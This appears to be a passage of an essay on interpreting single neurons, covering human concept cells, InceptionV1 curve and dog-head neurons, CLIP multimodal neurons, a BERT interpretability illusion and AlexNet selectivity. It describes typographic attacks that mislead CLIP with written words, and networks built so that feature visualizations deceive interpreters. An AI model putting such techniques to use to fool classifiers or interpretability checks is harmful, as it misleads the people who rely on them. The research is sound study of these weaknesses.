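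There is also reason to think that each neuron responds to more than one thing. If each responded to only one of 10,000 things, a set of 100 pictures would include that thing 1% of the time, and about ten of the 993 units would respond. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found 132. Some of the excess is because they chose pictures familiar to the patient, but they also took the ease of finding pictures that made cells respond as a sign that each cell might represent more than one class of images.

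Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They define a neuron's sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make it fire. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand, and a neuron responds to *r* of *S* pictures, then the probability of each value afterwards is proportional to

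*a*ʳ(1 − *a*)ˢ⁻ʳ

For a neuron that responds to one picture out of 100, this peaks at 1%. But a neuron that responds to only one thing in the world would give the same result if that thing were among the 100 pictures. One neuron is therefore weak evidence, so Waydo and colleagues combined data from 1,425 units across 34 sessions with 11 patients, including the units that never responded.

Their average estimate was 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the patient met those things equally often, a neuron's precision for any one of them would be 2% or less. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so one picture would activate about 5 million.

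The estimate depends on the threshold for a response. When Waydo and colleagues lowered the threshold from five standard deviations to three, the average rose to 1.2%. They regard their figures as upper bounds, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and patients saw unusually familiar pictures. But some of the recorded cells may have played no part in recognising objects, which would make the estimate too low. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%.

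The model also assumes that all neurons share one level of sparseness, and the data don't fit that very well. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical session should contain about 16 responsive units, but the sessions averaged about eight. Those eight responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicted for 16. Some neurons probably respond to many more things than average and others to far fewer.

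Waydo and colleagues also consider that the neurons might signal that something is familiar or recent. Each neuron might then respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the patient is currently keeping track of in memory. This would preserve the low firing rate but change what the neuron represents, since it might stop responding to Aniston once the patient was no longer keeping track of her.

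When a concept cell responds to more than one thing, those things are often related. When tested again a day later, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. A neuron that fired for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda, another *Star Wars* character, and the Oprah Winfrey neuron also responded, though more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. By contrast, the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to concepts with no obvious connection. A concept cell could represent something broader than one person, or it could help store associations between people. In the 2005 recordings, eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals or objects, but six of those eight were multi-units, so some may have combined signals from two neurons that each responded to only one.

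### The dispute over grandmother cells

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers challenged the common view that the brain represents each thing by a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. He defended the idea that a neuron can code for one familiar thing. Bowers explains in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that such a neuron fires most strongly for its own category and may fire less strongly for similar ones. In his account, the person recognises the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

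Bowers thinks critics have mostly attacked a theory that nobody holds. Plaut and McClelland objected that the brain could not spare a neuron for one particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers answers that it needs one only if McClelland can tell that tulip from others, and that otherwise a neuron for tulips in general is enough. Chang and Tsao found in 2017 that face neurons in monkeys each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", so identifying a face took about 200 neurons. Bowers replies that the monkeys did not know the people in the photographs, and that the theory he defends predicts dedicated neurons only for familiar faces. That seems logically sound, but it does not undermine Chang and Tsao's evidence that the brain uses a distributed code for unfamiliar faces.

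In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) praise Bowers for bringing psychological models and neural recordings together, but disagree with several of his claims. They argue that distributed codes and grandmother cells lie on one continuum, and that real data rarely allow a clean division. They think it makes more sense to measure how sparse the code is, which may differ between brain areas, with distributed codes in the first sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones higher up.

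The Lisa Kudrow response shows why it is hard to settle the dispute with recordings. Bowers can treat it as a response to someone similar that falls below the threshold for recognition, while his opponents can say the neuron also represents Kudrow. Nobody has measured that threshold independently, and if researchers can choose it after seeing the data, any neuron with one strongest response can count as a grandmother cell. *The Value of Failure in Science* makes the related objection that showing grandmother cells are biologically possible is too weak a standard.

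Recordings from many units at once make the strictest version of the theory unlikely. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients as they looked at 100 images, ten from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the units' combined activity could identify the category of images it had not been trained on. If every unit had responded to exactly one image, training on nine images in a category would not have helped the classifier categorize the tenth. The results are consistent with Bowers's version, which allows weaker responses to similar things and neurons for whole categories.

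### New stories, new questions and written names

Most of the early tests showed patients different pictures of the same person or thing, while more recent ones have varied the situation in which patients encounter it. In rodents and monkeys, neurons in the hippocampus often fire differently when the same item appears in a different context. Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether human neurons also do this by having patients learn simple stories that placed the same person in different contexts. Quian Quiroga (2025), in *Evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans*, reports that the neurons' firing did not depend on the context.

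Quian Quiroga proposes that the brain stores two meetings with a friend by using the same cells for the friend and different cells for each place. This would help it generalise from one meeting to another. But failing to detect an effect of context does not rule out a small one.

*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reported some exceptions in a different task. The study recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", followed by two of four pictures, and the patient chose the picture that best answered the question. The "context" was the question. Each session used the same four pictures throughout, so the experiment tested whether a neuron's response depends on the question, not whether it persists when the photograph or background changes.

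Which picture was shown affected 597 neurons, and which question was asked affected 200. Only 73 neurons were in both groups, so 88% of the picture neurons showed no overall effect of the question. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired for any picture after "Older?", and a third fired for a hamburger but more strongly when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life. In 50 neurons, the effect of the picture depended on the question. For example, one fired for a train only when the question was about the image's brightness.

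Bausch and colleagues conclude that largely separate groups of neurons carry content and context. The separation is only partial. The question affected 12% of the picture neurons but only 5% of the others, and in the hippocampus it affected 21% of the picture neurons. The researchers used a strict statistical threshold that chance alone would pass in about one of every 1,000 tests, so the effects they found are more credible, but they could easily have missed weaker ones among the other 524 neurons.

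*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer count of neurons that respond to names. The researchers followed 1,415 units in 17 patients through an evening, a night and the next morning. Of these, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units, and 86 of those (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. Each of the 314 units had one preferred picture because the researchers had removed the others, so this is not a finding about the brain.

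Patients then learned a story built from the pictures and recalled it. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, while the patient was trying to recall it. No image of the person was visible then, so visual details cannot explain the response. This is better evidence that the cells respond to the concept itself than responses to more photographs would be. It also fits the view that these cells have more to do with memory than with vision.

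### What recordings leave open

All of these studies recorded neurons without changing their firing. Some of the correlations come close to suggesting a causal role. For example, Bausch and colleagues found that after patients practised pairing pictures with questions, the firing of picture neurons in one area predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. But a third area that drives both could produce the same pattern.

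Intervening on neurons can add evidence that the brain uses their activity. In a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. A weak current into a spot where the neurons responded most strongly to one direction shifted the monkeys' answers towards that direction, although the dots had not changed. So later stages of the brain were using the activity of those neurons to judge motion, or at least could use it.

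No one appears to have published an experiment that stimulated or silenced an identified concept cell and measured what the patient then saw or remembered. The method used on the monkeys would not transfer easily, because the current excites a whole cluster of neurons. This works for motion because neighbouring neurons in that area prefer similar directions, but concept cells do not seem to be grouped by concept. In Waydo and colleagues' sessions, only about 4% of pictures made two or more units respond, so a current strong enough to excite a cluster would probably activate cells for many unrelated things.

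Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive images normally. People therefore probably don't need concept cells to see what is in a picture, however well the cells' firing identifies it. The effects of this damage fit a role in memory better, but too much tissue is lost to show what any one cell contributes. Even Lettvin's imaginary operation would be hard to interpret, because the surgeon would have to remove about 5 million neurons for one concept, by Waydo and colleagues' estimate, and each would also respond to dozens of other things.

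## What does a thorough case for a single artificial neuron look like?

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and record any of its neurons on millions of images, but they can do neither with a patient's brain. In 2020, Olah and other researchers at OpenAI used this access to study ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, which took months instead of the week they had expected.

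The ten neurons, in a fairly early layer called 3b, respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves facing a different way. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs, so its training didn't directly reward detecting curves. The team chose these neurons because researchers broadly accept that networks detect straight edges but disagree about whether they detect dog heads, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows controlled tests.

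Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four involve showing images to the network to test what makes the neurons fire and how much context matters. The other three involve reading the network's weights. Only one of the seven examines how the network uses the curve neurons' activations, by looking at the later neurons that receive them.

### What makes a curve neuron fire

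The first argument comes from feature visualization, which searches for an image that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, the search always produced curves, even when the team rewarded it for finding different kinds of image. The search adds only what raises the activation, so the curves themselves must be making the neuron fire, not something that accompanies them in photographs. But the method explores only the strongest responses, and other researchers have questioned how much such images reveal about a neuron's ordinary behaviour.

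The second argument uses ordinary images from ImageNet. The neuron the team examined most closely, 3b:379, fires in about 11% of cases. The images that activate it most contain clear curves at its preferred orientation, while those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. The inputs that push it furthest below its firing point are curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation.

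To check this impression, one of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The sample included equal numbers of images from each activation range, because a random sample would have contained almost no strong responses. The labels matched the activations well, and images that strongly activated the neuron reliably contained a curve.

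The team traced the neuron's input and found that it was not a clock detector, even though many of its top images showed clocks. Before its final step, the neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum, so each term in the sum is the exact contribution of one earlier neuron at one position. The team turned these contributions back into pictures, which showed the curved part of the image.

The same pictures revealed faint curves in many images that the researcher had labelled as having none. The team took this as a sign that the neuron found curves better than he did. They may be right, but the evidence is somewhat circular because the earlier neurons used to reveal the faint curves include cruder curve detectors. A more independent check would be to measure the pixels directly or ask other people to look for curves in the same images.

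A more serious weakness is that the neuron rarely fires strongly. As a result, when the team weighted the labelled images by how often each activation occurs, most curves were in images where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They did not publish a recall figure because errors among the huge number of weak and silent cases would have dominated it.

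They instead measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation, which gives strong responses more weight. Suppose a neuron fires on 105 images, with an activation of 1 on the 100 that contain no curve and 30 on the five that do. Its precision is only about 5%, but the five images with curves account for 150 of the 250 units of total activation, or 60%. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%. The team thinks labelling errors and noisy images can account for the rest. Average activation is a sensible measure if later layers respond roughly in proportion to the neuron's activation, but by this measure almost half of the neuron's output came from images without a confirmed curve.

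The third argument, which uses drawn images, provides the best evidence of invariance. Some simple drawings of curves activated 3b:379 as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The neuron also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partly to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. The response to straight edges is not so surprising, since a straight edge is the limiting case of a curve with an infinite radius.

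The team also drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. It fired weakly when one side of an angle lined up with part of the preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole angle resembled the curve. Rounding the corner increased the response further.

However, some barely visible changes in a drawn curve's orientation or radius shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team therefore calls the neurons "fragile and non-robust", and expects that changing pixels freely would reveal worse failures. The neuron is invariant to large changes in colour but not to every small change in shape. The neurons also respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the marks around a clock face. These lines aren't part of what people mean by "curve", and there is no settled explanation for why they strengthen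 the response.

The fourth argument is joint tuning. The team took images that activated one curve neuron and rotated them. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. No single neuron is invariant to rotation, but this pattern suggests that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape. Olah and colleagues describe the family as covering the full circle, but the more detailed measurements show two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps.

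### Reading the weights

The fifth argument explains how the network builds a curve neuron. Each curve neuron receives input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer, across a five-by-five grid of positions. Detectors that prefer a similar orientation have positive weights along a curve in the grid, so the neuron adds up evidence of short curved pieces along a longer curve. Detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so they suppress the response. This pattern of weights rotates from one curve neuron to the next.

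Examining the weights can reveal causes of firing that nobody thought to test with images. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, although they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, which could matter in combination. The connection also passes through a small intermediate layer, and they simplified the calculation by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores the step in that layer that replaces negative values with zero.

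The sixth argument concerns the next layer, where the curve neurons feed into detectors for circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces. Olah and colleagues report that these detectors use the curve neurons in the expected way. This is evidence that the network uses the curve neurons, because changing a curve neuron's activation would change the input to a circle detector. But the weights alone don't show how much the circle detector depends on that input, or whether the network's final classification would change without it.

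*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested more directly how a circle detector is put together, by looking for the weights that a unit needs to keep its responses to chosen images. It found that a circle detector needed different weights for arcs at different rotations, but shared weights for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This is what we would expect if the circle detector combines separate curve detectors that each tolerate changes in size.

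For the seventh argument, the team built a copy of the curve neurons by hand. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the copy with the real neurons on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

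This is a demanding test of the explanation in the fifth argument, because the copy would probably not have worked if the team had badly misunderstood the algorithm. But the copy was less robust to colours and textures than the original, so the team explains how the network detects curved shapes more fully than how the neurons ignore context.

### What the team meant by causality

The team separates several claims that people might mean by "this neuron detects curves". Causality is the claim that the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something correlated with them. Generality is the claim that it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity is the claim that it has no meaningful second function. The team relies mainly on feature visualization and the traced inputs for causality, and on drawn images for generality. For purity, it uses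 the hand-labelled images and the traced inputs to argue that any second function must be rare.

All three claims are about what makes the neuron fire, and all three could be true even if the network did not use the neuron's output. "Causality" here means that curves cause the neuron to fire, not that its firing affects later layers. Only the sixth argument supports the claim that the firing has such an effect.

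Purity also depends on how researchers describe the concept. A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, at first seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles, which looked like a second function. The images that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The neuron makes sense as a single feature if it is described as a detector of tilted circles. The team treats this as an example of how subjective these judgements can be. If researchers can keep adjusting a description until it covers every response, they need new images to test the final version.

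Later work raises doubts about whether single neurons are the right units here. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known neurons. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further and argue that all the curve neurons read from one continuous structure. In the simplest such structure, the layer's activations for curves of every orientation form a ring, ordered by orientation, and each neuron fires for one stretch of it.

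If Fel and colleagues are right, the evidence that 3b:379 responds to curves still stands, but the neuron gives only a coarse reading of a larger feature. The network may represent orientation as a continuous quantity that would look like ten categories to people who study ten neurons separately. A continuous representation would also explain why the neurons' preferred orientations have gaps between them even though the network can represent the curves that fall there.

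The curve neurons are also an unusually favourable case. According to Olah, by 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Few of those neurons can have been studied nearly as closely as 3b:379.

### Building a dog-head detector that ignores direction

Dog heads are harder to draw than curves, so Olah and colleagues relied more on the weights to study InceptionV1's dog-head neurons. A neuron that fires for dogs' heads could really be detecting snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads. For one such neuron, 4b:409, feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a real head, which makes both alternatives less likely.

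The network has to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons are used for this. Over three layers, it has two mirrored sets of detectors, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each set suppresses the other. Neurons in a later layer add the two and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

The network thus builds invariance to direction out of detectors that lack it.

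The weights also help distinguish this mechanism from a cruder one, in which a neuron responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Such a neuron would pass the same test by firing for dogs facing left and right, but it would also fire for a jumble of parts. In InceptionV1, the weights make a "head with neck" detector respond to a head only on the correct side of the neck. Where the left-facing and right-facing pathways merge, the weights extend differently for each, so that the snouts line up. These weights are only part of the mechanism, because parts of heads also influence the final detectors through more direct connections. Showing the neuron images of dogs with their features rearranged would be a good way to measure how much those connections contribute.

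There is some direct evidence that the network uses this circuit. According to Olah's slides, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This tests only one component, since the neuron that responds to both directions was left in place. The pattern of errors is informative because general damage to the network would probably affect animals facing both ways. But the slides give no error rates, so they don't show how large the effect was or how many left-facing animals the network also misclassified.

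### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce matching outputs for an image and its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in several versions of CLIP. They found neurons that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and images of written words.

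The best-known example, neuron 244, responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". But a person neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces and barely to drawings of them or to text. The Spider-Man neuron resembles neurons in the human brain that responded to both the picture and the name of a famous person, such as Halle Berry.

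In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht finds the comparison with human neurons a little strange. CLIP has to match pictures with captions, so it needs high-level features that connect the two, although it is still surprising that some of them appear in single neurons. Feucht also notes that the interpretation of the human neurons is disputed.

Goh and colleagues interpreted the neurons mainly from feature visualization, the images that activated each neuron most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. They extended feature visualization to steer the search towards a theme, such as faces or text. This helps with a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, since an ordinary search may find only one of them or blend them into nonsense. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic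 with parts they could interpret, and they could not explain the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines a few neurons more thoroughly. For one that responds to Donald Trump, researchers hand-labelled about 650 images from across its range of activation, without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. As with the curve neuron, this measures precision at high activations and gives little information about recall.

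To address that, they searched for photographs of 11 people giving speeches at a microphone and compared the neuron's responses. The setting was roughly the same in each photograph, so a general response to politicians or microphones would have shown up. The neuron responded most strongly to photographs of Trump and more weakly to those of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

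Many of these neurons have a similarly wide range of weaker responses. The Spider-Man neuron responds to ordinary spiders, to Peter Parker and to other heroes and villains from the same stories. A photograph of a garden spider is a false positive if the neuron's concept is the character Spider-Man, but not if the concept is anything associated with him. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of these neurons as detecting topics, and worry that calling them "concept neurons" would encourage people to read too much into them.

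A neuron can also respond strongly to one kind of thing and more weakly to another. A neuron for East Africa fires most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, but its more common, medium-strength responses are mostly to people's ethnicity. Anyone who named it after the images that activate it most strongly would miss what it usually responds to. Other neurons respond to several subjects that have only a superficial link, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

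Responses to text have limits too. A "positivity" neuron responds to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, but Goh and colleagues found no case of the network connecting a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Some concepts also have no neuron of their own. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information is spread across many neurons.

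### How a written word changes the classification

If a neuron responds equally to an object and its name, you can't tell from its activation which of the two is in the image. Goh and colleagues exploited this by writing "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua. The probability that the network assigned to "pizza" rose to 83.7%, while the probability of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. Handwritten labels on real objects often caused misclassification too.

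They then measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always placing the words at the same eight positions. They counted an attack as successful if it made the intended wrong class the network's top answer, and they excluded images the network had already put in that class. The table gives four of the results for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations.

| Word added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
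|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The researchers chose "trash", "meow" and "$$$" after looking for neurons that respond to text. For example, a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs. They correctly predicted from the neurons' responses that adding this text to an image would change its classification, which suggests that the network uses the neurons. But the added text changes many activations at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one neuron. Adding "shark" also changed the classification, and the researchers found that word just by trying class names.

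Goh and colleagues tested some of the emotion neurons more directly. They gave the image network a blank image, artificially raised one neuron's activation, and found that the match with the corresponding emotion word increased. This technique, called steering, shows that the neuron can influence CLIP's output, but not how much CLIP relies on it for ordinary photographs. One would also expect an effect on the output because these neurons were in the last layer before the comparison with text.

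The errors may also exaggerate CLIP's confusion. The classifier must assign one class to a picture containing both a chihuahua and the word "pizza", and it has no option for a dog with writing over it. More detailed captions reduced the effect considerably in later tests, so at least some information about the real object survives.

Later work on this weakness has studied attention heads, which move information from one position in an image to another, instead of neurons. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found specialised heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that pick up information about written words and pass it to the position where the network collects its summary of the image. They used this finding to develop a defence that requires no retraining and improves resistance to misleading words by up to 19.6%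 on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, while keeping accuracy high on images without added text. Their causal evidence is about how CLIP reads words in general, and doesn't show how much that reading depends on a neuron such as the one for Spider-Man.

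## How can a neuron respond across contexts and still not represent the concept?

Researchers spent months testing the label they gave the curve neurons. They label most neurons much faster, often from a handful of inputs that activate them strongly. Such a label can be wrong even when the inputs look very different, because the inputs may share something besides the concept.

### Grass behind the objects

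*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a real grass neuron. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network on ImageNet and, for a random sample of its units, looked at the nine image patches that activated each one most. The nine patches for one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common. To find out what had activated this unit, they kept its activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. The resulting pictures showed the grass in the background but not the objects in front of it.

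If most of ImageNet's grass had been behind dogs, the nine patches would probably have looked like evidence of a dog detector.

To check their method, Zeiler and Fergus covered different parts of three test images with a grey square. A unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region indicated by the reversed pictures. The experiment also showed that the most active unit need not matter most to the network's answer. In one image, the strongest unit responded to text on the side of a car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

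Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, give some idea of how often units respond to an object's surroundings. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the score for that class. They calculated a unit's contribution by multiplying its average activation on images the network assigns to the class by the weight from the unit to the class. This gave 1,160 class-unit pairs.

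For each pair, five paid online workers saw the five images from the class that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where the unit was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it even more. The workers decided whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 pairs (14%), the majority chose a separate object or the background. These pairs came from 93 of the 232 classes.

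In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. Altering the image to increase the activation made the wires more prominent, which suggests that the unit responds to wires and that naming it after the animal in its top images would be wrong. The unit may still be a human-interpretable feature. People can say what it responds to, and the network uses it, since Singla and Feizi picked only units that contribute to the class score.

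We can't infer from the 14% figure how common these units are in general, because Singla and Feizi chose many of the classes for being ones that networks were especially good or bad at. The workers could also catch only cues in a part of the image separate from the main object. A unit that responds to fur would count as tracking the dog, because fur is part of the dog. Some of the other 1,000 pairs are probably like this.

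### One neuron with three apparent meanings

A collection of text can mislead even more than a collection of photographs, because it usually comes from one source with its own subjects and style. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection and a different clear meaning in another.

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a version that summarises a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a collection of online novels.

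Neuron 221 responded to different patterns in different text collections. Its top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, its top sentences described a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had used only one collection would have had an obvious label for the neuron and no sign that the label didn't fit the others.

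To see how general this was, the researchers had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection.

| Ten sentences shown | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
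|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. They found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a pattern in the top ten sentences is not evidence that a particular neuron is special. This may be partly because the 768 numbers the researchers studied are coordinates with no separate activation functions. By Elhage and colleagues' argument, there is little reason to expect such coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions. The results might be different for neurons inside BERT's layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues informally checked two earlier layers and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they studied the same kind of coordinates.

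Their explanation starts with BERT giving similar sentences similar numbers, so that sentences about one subject cluster together. Each collection also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. If you move through the Quora region in any direction, the last few sentences you reach will often be close neighbours, and therefore alike, but the same direction through the novels leads to a different cluster.

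A test of this compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more than twice as much for directions with an apparent pattern as for those without one, although the overlap was small in both cases. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

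Some of BERT's directions do keep their meaning across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each word appeared in each group. In any single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This trend appeared in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one collection held up in all four.

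### What the strongest responses leave out

Even within one collection, a neuron's top inputs can be a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Jeffrey Bowers, who has defended the idea of grandmother cells, was one of the researchers, so the group was not hostile to selective neurons.

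Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same object. Gale and colleagues later applied a version of this criterion to the 721,536 ImageNet images that AlexNet classified correctly. One unit, fc6.1199, passed easily because 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But the set contained 1,241 monarch butterflies, so recall at this threshold was only about 5%. The other butterflies were spread across the whole range of activations, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

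Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in more of the other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest "informedness", which is the share of butterflies above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit's score was high, at 0.82 out of a possible 1, but only about one image in 580 shows a monarch butterfly. Even if 10% of the other images exceed the threshold, they outnumber the butterflies by more than 50 to one. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold did not show a monarch butterfly. Their other figures imply a slightly lower percentage, but either way, a response above the threshold is very weak evidence of a butterfly.

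Another common measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activation on one class, *a*, with its average on everything else, *b*:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined in the next layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9. But a unit can score about this high and still detect its concept poorly. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on 20% of butterfly images and 1% of other images, and 0 on the rest. Its average activation would be 2 on butterfly images and 0.1 on other images, which gives a score of 0.90. Yet it would not respond to 80% of the butterfly images, and only about 3% of the images that activate it would show a butterfly.

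A much stricter measure is the percentage of images in a class that activate a unit more than any image from another class does. A perfect detector would score 100%. The best unit in AlexNet, which was also selective for monarch butterflies, scored 8%. Gale and colleagues also examined three units in newer networks that another method had rated as the best bus detectors. None reached 75% precision on its top 60 images.

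These results count against the label "monarch butterfly", but they don't show that fc6.1199 has no interpretable meaning. It might respond to a wing pattern visible in only some of the photographs. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other classes. They also accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology. A researcher would have to look at images from the whole range of activations to find a better description, as the team that studied the curve neurons did.

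### Computed images that mislead

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a collection of photographs, but the images it computes often activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does.

People also struggle to interpret these images. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 computed images for each of more than 3,000 AlexNet units and asked whether the images had an object in common. In the two hidden layers they tested, fewer than 5% of the units had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object. Even for those units, the object people named matched the class of the unit's top photograph only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other. For output units, which training had assigned to particular classes, the match rate was 95%.

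Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the computed images have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. For example, they added a unit, A, to InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when someone visualizes it. They used two existing units, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. With *k* as a very large number, the circuit works like this:

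- B = max(0, D − *k*E)
- C = max(0, F − *k*(1 − E))
- A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The search therefore looks for an image that activates the doughnut unit. When Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to make the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

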